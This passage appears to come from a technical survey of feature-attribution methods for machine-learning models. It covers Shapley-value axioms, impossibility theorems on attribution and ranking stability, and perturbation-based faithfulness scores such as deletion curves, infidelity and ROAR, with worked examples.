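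Two accounts of the same mechanism cannot both be correct if they contradict each other. Suppose one research team claims that a certain attention head in a language model supplies the name "Mary", so that the model would answer "John" without it, and another team claims that the answer would stay the same. If they mean the same model, sentence and way of switching the head off, one of them is wrong, and an experiment can show which. It is harder to decide between two proposed circuits that describe different intermediate steps but have both predicted the outcome of every experiment so far. The existing evidence cannot show which is right, so researchers need to find an experiment that can, rather than declare both circuits correct.

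## Mathematical limits on assigning contributions to variables

The rule that splits the output of AND 90 to 10 is arithmetically sound, and so are countless others. To exclude such rules without knowing the correct answer, researchers proposed axioms, general conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet. Sarpong and Commey give two reasons for the appeal of axioms. Researchers can prove whether a method meets an axiom, so the result holds for every dataset and network, while an experiment covers only the cases tested. And if plausible axioms ruled out every method but one, its attributions could stand in for the ground truth that nobody can measure.

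### Four axioms and one formula

A theorem of Shapley's appears to do exactly this. Here the players are the model's variables, and a game is a rule v that assigns a value v(S) to every set S of variables that may be present. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the value with all variables present minus the value with none. This is the summation property.
- Dummy: a variable that never changes the value gets zero.
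- Symmetry: two variables that are interchangeable in the game get equal attributions.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms (dummy, symmetry, efficiency and linearity). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof. It starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of a certain team is present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, variables outside the team get nothing. By symmetry the members get equal amounts, and by efficiency these amounts add up to 1, so each of k members gets 1/k. Every other game is a weighted sum of such team games, so by linearity its attributions are the same weighted sum of the team games' attributions. For example, the OR of two binary variables equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Each variable gets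 1 from its own one-member team and −1/2 from the two-member team, for a total of 1/2.

The 90-to-10 rule meets every axiom except symmetry. Lundberg and Lee thought that symmetry followed from their other conditions, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample using the product x₁x₂x₃ with all three variables equal to 1. A rule that always adds the variables in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives all the credit to x₃ and none to the others. This rule meets Lundberg and Lee's other conditions, but Shapley values divide the credit equally among the three variables.

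The axioms are also less obviously appropriate for explaining models than for sharing money. Efficiency, for example, matters only when dividing a total. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and drops symmetry so that causal knowledge can influence the attributions.

### Many games for one model

Even someone who accepts all four axioms must first choose a game, which includes deciding how to remove a variable. A network with ten inputs cannot run on nine, so a removed value must be replaced. One option is to use the value from a fixed baseline. Another, marginal removal, draws replacements from the data regardless of the values still present and averages the outputs. Conditional removal, as in the thermometer example, averages the outputs only over cases that match the values still present.

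An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how much this matters. A model computes y² and ignores its other input, x. Nearly all the data consist of two equally common cases, (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), and there is one very rare case, (5, 5), where the output is 25. The attributions at (5, 5) are as follows (the two baselines are added here for comparison):

| How missing values are replaced | x | y |
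|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
| Baseline (1, 2) | 0 | 21 |
| Marginal removal | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional removal | 11.25 | 11.25 |

All four rows are Shapley values, and each is the only answer that meets the axioms for its game. In the last row, x = 5 singles out the rare case. Before either variable is known, the expected output is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Revealing x raises it to 25, and revealing y then adds nothing. In the other order, y gets the whole increase of 22.5. Averaging the two orders gives each variable 11.25.

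This attribution violates no axiom. The dummy axiom covers only variables that never change the game, and x does change the conditional game. But the person reading the attribution usually cares about the model, which ignores x. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a company could keep a protected attribute out of its model and still receive a report in which that attribute contributes heavily. As with suppressor variables, the number correctly measures a property of the data, namely how much learning x changes our expectation of the output.

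The effect also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten variables, but conditional removal also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. If variables are measured so finely that no other patient shares any of the input's values, revealing any single value identifies the patient, and all variables get equal attributions whatever the function is. Practitioners therefore have to smooth the data or estimate the conditional distribution, which is typically unknown, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). When Sundararajan and Najmi varied the amount of smoothing, the attributions changed.

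Marginal removal can also define different games, depending on how the replacement values are drawn. Suppose the model is x₁x₂, the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and the output to be explained is at (1, 1). Taking both replacement values from the same record gives an average output of 0.5 and attributions of 0.25 each. Drawing them separately brings in combinations such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data, so the average output is 0.25 and each variable gets 0.375.

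For variables that can take any value on a scale, infinitely many methods meet the four axioms, so additional axioms are needed to single one out. Sundararajan and Najmi list two sets of them. Both require that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the attributions. The first set also requires that raising a variable never lowers its attribution when the function never decreases in that variable, which leaves only the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. The second instead requires attributions proportional to the variables' values whenever the function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, which leaves only Integrated Gradients. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), which equals 216, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of 125 (added first) and 216 − 1 = 215 (added second), which is 170, and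 x₂ gets the remaining 46. Each method is the only one that meets its own set of axioms, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer either.

### Fitting a simple model somewhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe the choice in a different way. They show that eight common attribution methods all do the same thing: they replace the complicated model f by a linear model g that matches it as closely as possible on some set of inputs related to the explained input x₀. In symbols,

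g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

where G is the set of simple models, ξ is a random disturbance of x₀, and ℓ measures how far g is from f on the disturbed input. The methods differ in the disturbances, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether ℓ compares outputs or gradients.

| Method | Inputs on which it fits the linear model |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to x₀ |
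| SmoothGrad (an average of gradients) | Points scattered around x₀ by random noise |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the straight line from zero to x₀ |
| LIME | Copies of x₀ with random variables set to zero, weighted towards those most like x₀ |
| KernelSHAP (a common program for estimating SHAP) | The same kind of copies, with weights that produce Shapley values |

For the function x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2, while the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 1. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21, close to the 0.2 that the gradient predicts. If x falls to 0, the output drops by 1, which the average gradient predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts a drop of 2. Which measure to use therefore depends on whether someone wants to know the effect of a small change or of removing the variable.

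Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all inputs. Then for every explanation g* in G, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error reaches at least d(f, G). This is because, by the definition of d(f, G), g* must be wrong by at least that much on some input, and one can build a neighbourhood that contains that input.

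This isn't very alarming on its own, because the bad neighbourhood may be far away. Someone considering a change from 1 to 1.1 doesn't care how the explanation performs at 100. The theorem also sets no limit if f belongs to G, because then d(f, G) is zero and one linear model can match f everywhere. Han and colleagues use this special case to choose between methods, on the grounds that a method should at least return the model itself when the model is linear. That requirement can eliminate a method, but it doesn't help a user with a non-linear model decide which neighbourhood matters.

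### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a user who looks only at a variable's attribution may do no better than guessing at how even a small change in that variable would affect the output. The theorem covers every method with two properties, including Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP.

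The first is the summation property, or completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline inputs. The second is a form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then the attribution of variable j must be what the method would give for fⱼ alone.

They also assume that the class of models is rich enough to include, for each kind of local behaviour the user wants to tell apart, models that behave that way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, meet this condition. Finally, some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the region the user is asking about, though not outside the range of possible inputs.

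An example with one variable shows how the proof works. Let the input be 0 and the baseline 2, and suppose the user wants to know how a model behaves between −1 and 1. Model A outputs x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that. Model B outputs −x up to x = 1 and x − 2 after that. Between −1 and 1, A rises and B falls. Both models output 0 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the summation property forces an attribution of 0 − 0 = 0 for both.

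We can give model A any other attribution by changing it only beyond x = 1, which leaves its behaviour near the input unchanged. For example, if its slope beyond x = 1 is −6, its output at the baseline is 1 − 6 = −5, and the attribution becomes 5. With many variables, linearity lets us repeat the construction for a single variable and ignore the others. Any attribution is therefore compatible with any local behaviour.

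Now suppose the user has some rule, possibly with an element of chance, for deciding from the attribution whether the output rises or falls. Since A and B have the same attribution, the rule answers "falls" with the same probability h for both. It is right about A with probability 1 − h and right about B with probability h, and these add up to 1, just as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as

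specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that rise, and sensitivity is the lowest over all that fall. The same argument applies to a user who wants to know whether the output reacts to a variable at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival. That inference isn't valid in general.

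Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what users can learn from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Other papers have misreported it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, whose own theorem comes later in this section, write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved the two properties incompatible, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

This is also a worst-case result: it shows that misleading pairs of models exist in a rich class, but not how often training produces one. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a calculation for simple models. One such model is f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from the standard normal distribution. When its output at x = 1 is explained using baseline inputs of −0.9 and 0.9, equally common, the attribution must be 0.19a − 1, while the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens about 31%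 of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least a quarter for a family of such cases.

Their experiments used five sets of tabular data (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained the networks' outputs on 20 test inputs. To measure how the output responded to a variable, they changed that variable in 20 steps across a range around its actual value and ran the network at each step. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising a variable would increase the output more than lowering it would, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that variable.

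SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images, where each variable was a single pixel.

This failure may come partly from how Bilodeau and colleagues interpreted attributions. To predict the direction of change, they took a larger attribution as a sign that raising the variable would help. But an attribution also depends on which side of the baseline the input lies. The loan applicant with a below-average income had an income contribution of −10, although more income would have raised the score. With an average baseline, about half of all inputs have this problem, even if the model is linear. The problem disappears if the baseline is the minimum value of every variable, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the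 average. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of interpreting attributions, but weaker evidence that no better interpretation would have worked on these networks. The theorem does cover every interpretation, but it concerns the worst case.

### Querying the model directly

The user in these examples has a precise question, and anyone who can run the model can often answer it without an attribution. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of the variable, and the question is whether moving the variable within a range of length δ leaves the output unchanged or changes it by at least ε. One can simply try n random values in that range and answer "sensitive" if any of them changes the output. This never raises a false alarm, and Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting a real effect as

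1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% after five runs of the model.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of variables that may change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. Their own SHAP calculations for tabular data would have taken more, about 50,000, if each of the 500 subsets of variables was combined with each of the 100 baseline inputs. For a whole photograph, this kind of search is infeasible. It also requires a bound on how fast the output can change, and users may not have a useful one for a large network.

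Local explanations do better when the model is known to be simple. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether the output reacts to a small enough change in a variable, but how small the change must be depends on how sharply the function bends. To make the general point precise, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed output. An explanation is informative if it narrows down the predictions these models could make on other, randomly chosen inputs.

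By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the model's slope and curvature are limited tightly enough, and SHAP becomes informative when the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with information about how stable or simple the model is. These limits are hard to meet for the models that most need explaining, but developers can measure stability and simplicity or build them into a model.

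### One ranking for many models

Everything so far concerns a single trained model, but developers retrain models all the time. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether one ranking of the variables can serve all the models that training might produce. They rank variables by their importance to a model as a whole, for example the average size of a variable's SHAP values over many inputs. They want the ranking to be:

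- faithful: if variable j is more important than k in a model, the ranking puts j above k;
- stable: the ranking is the same for all the models;
- complete: for any two variables, the ranking puts one above the other, so there are no ties.

"Complete" has nothing to do with sums here, unlike in the paper by Bilodeau and colleagues.

Suppose two variables, j and k, are correlated, and j is more important than k in model f but less important than k in an equally good model f′. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for f′, but faithfulness to f′ requires k above j, which contradicts this order. If the ranking places k above j instead, it is unfaithful to f. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

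If two variables play the same role in the data, swapping them in a good model produces an equally good model with their importances exchanged. Such pairs of models are a case of the Rashomon effect. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on this dataset with different random seeds, and the order of the two variables flipped 48% of the time. But correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. Another pair in the same data, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one variable was clearly more important. In a set of real consumer loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

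Caraker and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean version contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which here are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. Writing the theory in Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms.

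Some of the other results depend on stronger assumptions. For boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, Caraker and colleagues derive that training favours one of two variables with correlation ρ by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). The derivation uses axioms about how often the trees split on each variable. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a factor of 5.26, but in their experiments the ratio of splits was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. The proof is correct, but its axioms describe these trees poorly. Caraker and colleagues call their quantitative formulas order-of-magnitude predictions.

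A survey of 77 public datasets measured how common unstable rankings are, using 20 boosted-tree models trained on each dataset. It covered pairs of variables with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, at least 3 of the 20 models (more than 10%) ranked the two variables in the opposite order from the rest. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 variables and 93% for those with 20 or more.

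The paper's introduction describes the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important variable changes, but the survey counted a dataset if any two variables changed order, even at the bottom of the ranking. This also helps to explain the 93%, because a dataset with many variables has many pairs, and some pairs are likely to contain variables of nearly equal importance.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because a pair just at the threshold often goes undetected in a sample of 20 models. But the estimate can also err upward. A pair whose order flips in only 5% of models still has a 7.5% chance of reaching 3 out of 20, and with 50 independent pairs of this kind, at least one would do so 98% of the time. The survey is convincing evidence that some part of a ranking often depends on the random seed, but it doesn't measure how often this affects the variables people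 act on.

Caraker and colleagues used the breast cancer data to check whether the instability came from SHAP's own sampling errors. When they kept one neural network fixed and recomputed its SHAP values 20 times with different baseline samples, 11% of the pairs were unstable. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% were unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the models.

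Their remedy is to give up completeness. The developer trains perhaps 25 models, averages each variable's importance over them, and reports a tie when the difference between two variables is small compared with how much it varies between models. They calculate that keeping the flip rate of the averaged ranking below 5% takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference and σ is its standard deviation. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the formula gives about 120 models. With averages over 25 models, the pair still flipped 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with averages over 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so they probably had just one average and no other to compare it with.

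Averaging explanations across models also changes what is being explained. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and 25 models, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of the refused applicants would get a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. The averaged explanation gave everyone a stable reason. But a lender normally uses one model, and if that model relied on salary and hardly at all on bonuses, it would be false to tell the applicant that the two mattered equally. The theorem doesn't rule out a correct explanation here, because a ranking for one fixed model can be both faithful and complete (unless two variables are exactly equally important). Caraker and colleagues accept this, and for debugging a deployed model they suggest reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. The average is the better choice for a medical researcher who wants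 to know which measurements matter for a disease, because a ranking that changes with the random seed isn't evidence about the disease.

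## Scores computed by changing the input

Many attributions can satisfy the same axioms, so researchers also test attributions on the model itself. They change the input variables that an explanation ranks highest, rerun the model, and check whether the output responds as expected. This works for any model they can run and doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. Researchers who study the internals of networks score circuits similarly, by switching off components instead of changing input variables.

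In this section, f(x) is the model's output for whatever we want to explain, such as the probability that a film review is negative.

### Removing variables and keeping variables

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for rationales along with their annotated datasets. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when we remove the rationale R, and sufficiency is the drop when we keep only the rationale:

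comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

If the model relied on the rationale, removing it should lower the output a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If the rationale contains enough evidence for the prediction, removing everything else should barely lower the output, so a low sufficiency score is good, although the name suggests the opposite.

The two scores can differ greatly for the same explanation. Suppose we explain AND and OR at the input (1,1) with the rationale {x₁} and use 0 as the baseline for both variables. Removing x₁ gives the input (0,1), and keeping only x₁ gives (1,0).

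| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of {x₁} (high is good) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Sufficiency of {x₁} (low is good) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

On AND, {x₁} has the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency, and on OR the reverse is true. Both scores accurately measure what they are defined to measure. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when x₁ is removed, and sufficiency is the total change in output, which is 1, minus the rise when x₁ alone is added.

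A rationale that names both variables gets perfect scores on both functions, since removing everything lowers the output to 0 and keeping everything changes nothing. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of the same length. An attribution has no length, so DeYoung and colleagues turn it into several rationales, made up of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words, and average their scores. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over every length from 0 to L, the number of words in the text:

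average comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top l words) ]

This score depends only on the order of the words. The attributions (3, 2, 1) and (300, 2, 1) get the same mark.

### Curves, predicted changes and noise

For images, the best-known score of this kind is the deletion curve. The evaluator replaces the highest-ranked pixels with some neutral value, runs the model, replaces the next few pixels, and so on, and then plots the output against the number of deleted pixels. In the notation of Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, the score is the average height of the curve:

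deletion = 1/L × Σ f(x without its top k pixels), for k from 1 to L

A good ranking makes the output drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Some papers instead report the area above the curve, where higher is better. Another version deletes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. The model's output should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. If insertion and deletion both run to the end and use the same blank image, inserting pixels highest-ranked first produces the same images as deleting them lowest-ranked first, in reverse order.

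Infidelity tests the numbers in an attribution as well as their order. Let I be a random change that we subtract from the input. An attribution φ predicts that the output will fall by φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + …, and infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

infidelity = E[ ( φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + … − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

For AND at (1,1), suppose that I resets one of the two variables to 0, each with probability one half. The output always falls by 1, so the attribution (1, 1) has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) have an infidelity of 1/4. Gevaert and colleagues first multiply each attribution by the constant that fits best, to make methods with different units comparable. This doubles the Shapley values to (1, 1) and reduces their infidelity to 0, so the two attributions score differently only if this step is left out.

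Faithfulness correlation also uses the attribution values. We remove many random sets of n variables, record the drop in output and the sum of the attributions for each set, and calculate the correlation between the two. Sensitivity-n is almost the same score. Gevaert and colleagues draw 100 random sets, which is very few for a photograph with 50,000 pixels. When they removed random groups of image segments instead of single pixels, the score became much less noisy on large images.

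Prediction gaps replace removal with noise. The prediction gap on important variables, or PGI, is the average absolute change in the output when we add random noise to the k highest-ranked variables. The prediction gap on unimportant variables, or PGU, is the same quantity with noise on the remaining variables:

PGI = E| f(x) − f(x with noise on its top k variables) |

PGU = E| f(x) − f(x with noise on all the others) |

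A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Both scores use the absolute value of the change in output, so a rise counts as much as a fall.

### Three choices behind every score

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that all of these scores can be written as the same calculation. The designer of a score chooses which altered inputs to run (the comparisons), which of the model's responses count in the explanation's favour (the assessment rule) and how to combine the assessments into one number (the aggregation).

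| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Output falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Output stays high | Single comparison |
| Deletion | Input without its top 1, 2, 3, … variables | Output falls | Mean |
| Insertion | Blank input plus the top 1, 2, 3, … variables | Output is high | Mean |
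| Infidelity | Input with random changes | Output changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input without random sets of n variables | Larger falls for sets with larger attributions | Correlation |
| PGI | Input with noise on the top variables | Output changes | Mean |
| PGU | Input with noise on the other variables | Output stays the same | Mean |

To prove that the choices matter, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four variables that are each 0 or 1. At the input (1,1,1,1) its output is 20. Resetting a single variable to 0 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the variable. If only two variables remain at 1, the outputs include the following:

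- only x₁ and x₂: 1
- only x₃ and x₄: 6
- only x₂ and x₃: 7
- only x₁ and x₄: 5

They then compare three attributions, labelled A, B and C here. Infidelity uses changes to one variable at a time, and the other two scores use the two highest-ranked variables as the rationale.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
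| A = (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂ | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B = (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C = (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each score ranks a different attribution first, and any two of the scores rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. For example, A scores better than B on infidelity but worse on sufficiency. The model isn't especially strange, since switching a variable from 0 to 1 never lowers its output. A does badly on comprehensiveness because, although removing x₁ alone changes the output a great deal, removing x₃ and x₄ together changes it even more. The proof doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

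Researchers could disagree about scores because they mean different things by faithfulness, as people often do with fairness. They could also agree on what to measure but measure it with error. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and a rationale isn't one. The rationale {x₁} may mean that the output depends on x₁, or that x₁ is enough for the output. For AND, only the first claim is true. An attribution can likewise be read as a prediction of changes, a ranking, or a way to pick out a few variables.

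Shanklin and colleagues make a strong case against the thermometer view. Their framework reproduces every score exactly, so the scores differ in what they calculate, and more sampling would never make comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree about AND. Their case that everyone shares one concept of faithfulness is weaker. The framework covers only scores that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, so those scores were bound to share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation would reject all of them. Shanklin and colleagues mention this position and limit their conclusion to scores for attributions and rationales.

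If the scores are imperfect measures of the same thing, it makes sense to average them. But if they test different claims, combining them can hide differences between the results. For instance, subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives {x₁} a score of 0 on both AND (1 − 1) and OR (0 − 0). Users should instead choose the score that tests the claim they need, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants.

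### How reliable the scores are

The early evidence on reliability comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which uses methods from psychological testing. A test is valid if it measures what it should, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Without correct answers, nobody can check whether a test of explanations is valid, but researchers can check whether it is reliable, which a valid test must be.

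They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its outputs on all 10,000 test images with four methods: gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer. Their control was an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network. They scored every explanation by deletion in both orders, and by the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop in output when only that pixel changes.

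A score can be used to rank explanation methods on each image. Tomsett and colleagues measured how well these rankings agree across images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the values here ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. Average scores are therefore a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image. The low agreement doesn't prove that the scores are noisy, because a method may really do better on frogs than on ships, and the scores did vary by class.

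The correlation between the single-pixel correlation score and top-first deletion ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. Reversing the order of deletion nearly reversed the ranking of the methods. When the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, SHAP and gradients times input did best. When the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, even though the edge detector does not use the network. Both methods give low ranks to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over these areas removes little that helps to recognise the object.

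For SHAP, the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.77. A large drop is good in one order and bad in the other, so if Tomsett and colleagues correlated the raw scores, as their formula suggests, SHAP tended to do well by one score on the images where it did badly by the other. This is probably because the model's confidence in the class falls easily for some images, whichever pixels are removed.

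The replacement colour also mattered. Gradients times input scored best on top-first deletion when pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP scored best when they were replaced with random colours. The two versions of the same score had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

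Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14 explanation methods and eight image datasets. Correlations between different scores were again mostly low. Different versions of the same score agreed much more closely. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correlations between top-first deletion scores with average, blurred and random fillings were between 0.75 and 0.87. This is roughly what Shanklin and colleagues' account predicts, since only versions of the same quantity should be expected to agree. But some of the disagreement looks like measurement error, because the correlation between the average and random fillings for insertion was only 0.54.

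### Inputs unlike any in the training data

All of these scores assume that the output falls because the model has lost the information in the removed variables. But the output may fall simply because the changed input is unlike the training data, as when a photograph has hundreds of grey pixels or a review is missing half its words. The model was not trained to produce sensible outputs for such inputs.

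No method of filling in deleted pixels avoids this completely. Gevaert and colleagues point out that replacing a pixel with the average colour hardly changes it if it was already close to that colour, and that a large patch of one colour can preserve the shape of whatever it covers. Random colours destroy more information but add sharp speckle that ordinary photographs don't contain. Blurring avoids the speckle but may leave the object recognisable. As a precaution, Gevaert and colleagues delete at most 15% of the pixels, so their deletion scores hardly test how an attribution ranks the rest.

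Adding only a little noise doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, with data in four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). At the input (2, 2), the right explanation names x₁. Noise on x₂ never changes the output, so an explanation that wrongly names x₂ has a PGI of 0. Noise on x₁ changes the output only if it pushes x₁ below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about 3 times in 100,000, so the right explanation also has a PGI of practically 0. With a standard deviation of 2, its PGI rises to 0.16, but many of the altered points now lie in the gaps between clusters, where there are no data. Choosing a good standard deviation would require knowing in advance how far the important variables must move to change the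 output.

How much it matters that a changed input is unlike the training data depends on the question. If we want to know what the model would do when a clerk mistypes a number in one field, we need its output for the mistyped record, even if that record resembles nothing in the training data. But the model's output for a speckled photograph is a poor guide to which evidence in the real photograph led to the prediction.

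The best-known remedy is to retrain the model after removal, a method Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 and called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes an attribution for every training image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value, and trains a new model with the same architecture and starting weights on the altered images. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the highest-ranked pixels were important. Because the new model was trained on images containing the fixed value, such images are no longer off-distribution for it.

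However, ROAR then measures the accuracy of a different model. Suppose two columns of a medical dataset are exact copies and the original model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first column is correct. When we remove that column and retrain, the new model uses the second and is just as accurate, so the explanation scores badly on ROAR. The score correctly reflects that the first column contains nothing the others lack, but this is a property of the data, and the explanation was about the original model. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason.

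They add that the new model may learn from the removal itself. If an explanation method highlights whole dogs, removing them leaves dog-shaped grey patches, which are still easy to classify. Tomsett and colleagues also note that ROAR can score only methods, not individual explanations, and that training so many models takes a lot of computation.

### Scores that favour their own explanation method

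A score can also be circular, meaning that the choice of score already determines which explanation does best. Rawal and colleagues consider scores that treat an attribution as a linear prediction of the model's output around the explained input and measure the prediction's average error over a neighbourhood of altered inputs. Infidelity is one such score. For any of these scores, one can calculate the attribution with the smallest error. With squared errors and normally distributed noise around the input, which is how LIME works on numerical data, the best attribution is LIME's, and it approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero. If the neighbourhood consists of copies with some variables replaced by their averages, weighted as in KernelSHAP, the best attribution is SHAP's. Han and colleagues had already described these methods as linear fits on such neighbourhoods, so the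 choice of neighbourhood determines which method scores best.

We can see this with AND at (1,1). Suppose infidelity is computed over three removals, x₁ alone, x₂ alone and both together, and removing both counts w times as much as each single removal. Each removal lowers the output by 1. For an attribution (a, a), the total error is 2(a − 1)² + w(2a − 1)², which is smallest when a = (1 + w)/(1 + 2w). If w is 0, the best attribution is (1, 1), which matches the drop in output from removing each input alone. If w is 1, it is (2/3, 2/3), and as w grows it approaches the Shapley values (1/2, 1/2).

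In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explicitly chose the Shapley value as their standard, arguing that it is the only attribution with certain desirable properties. They estimated it by sampling and measured how far other attributions differed from it. To defend this choice, they reported that a method not based on Shapley values came closer to the standard than DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP. This result shows that DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values poorly on those networks, but not that Shapley values are the right standard.

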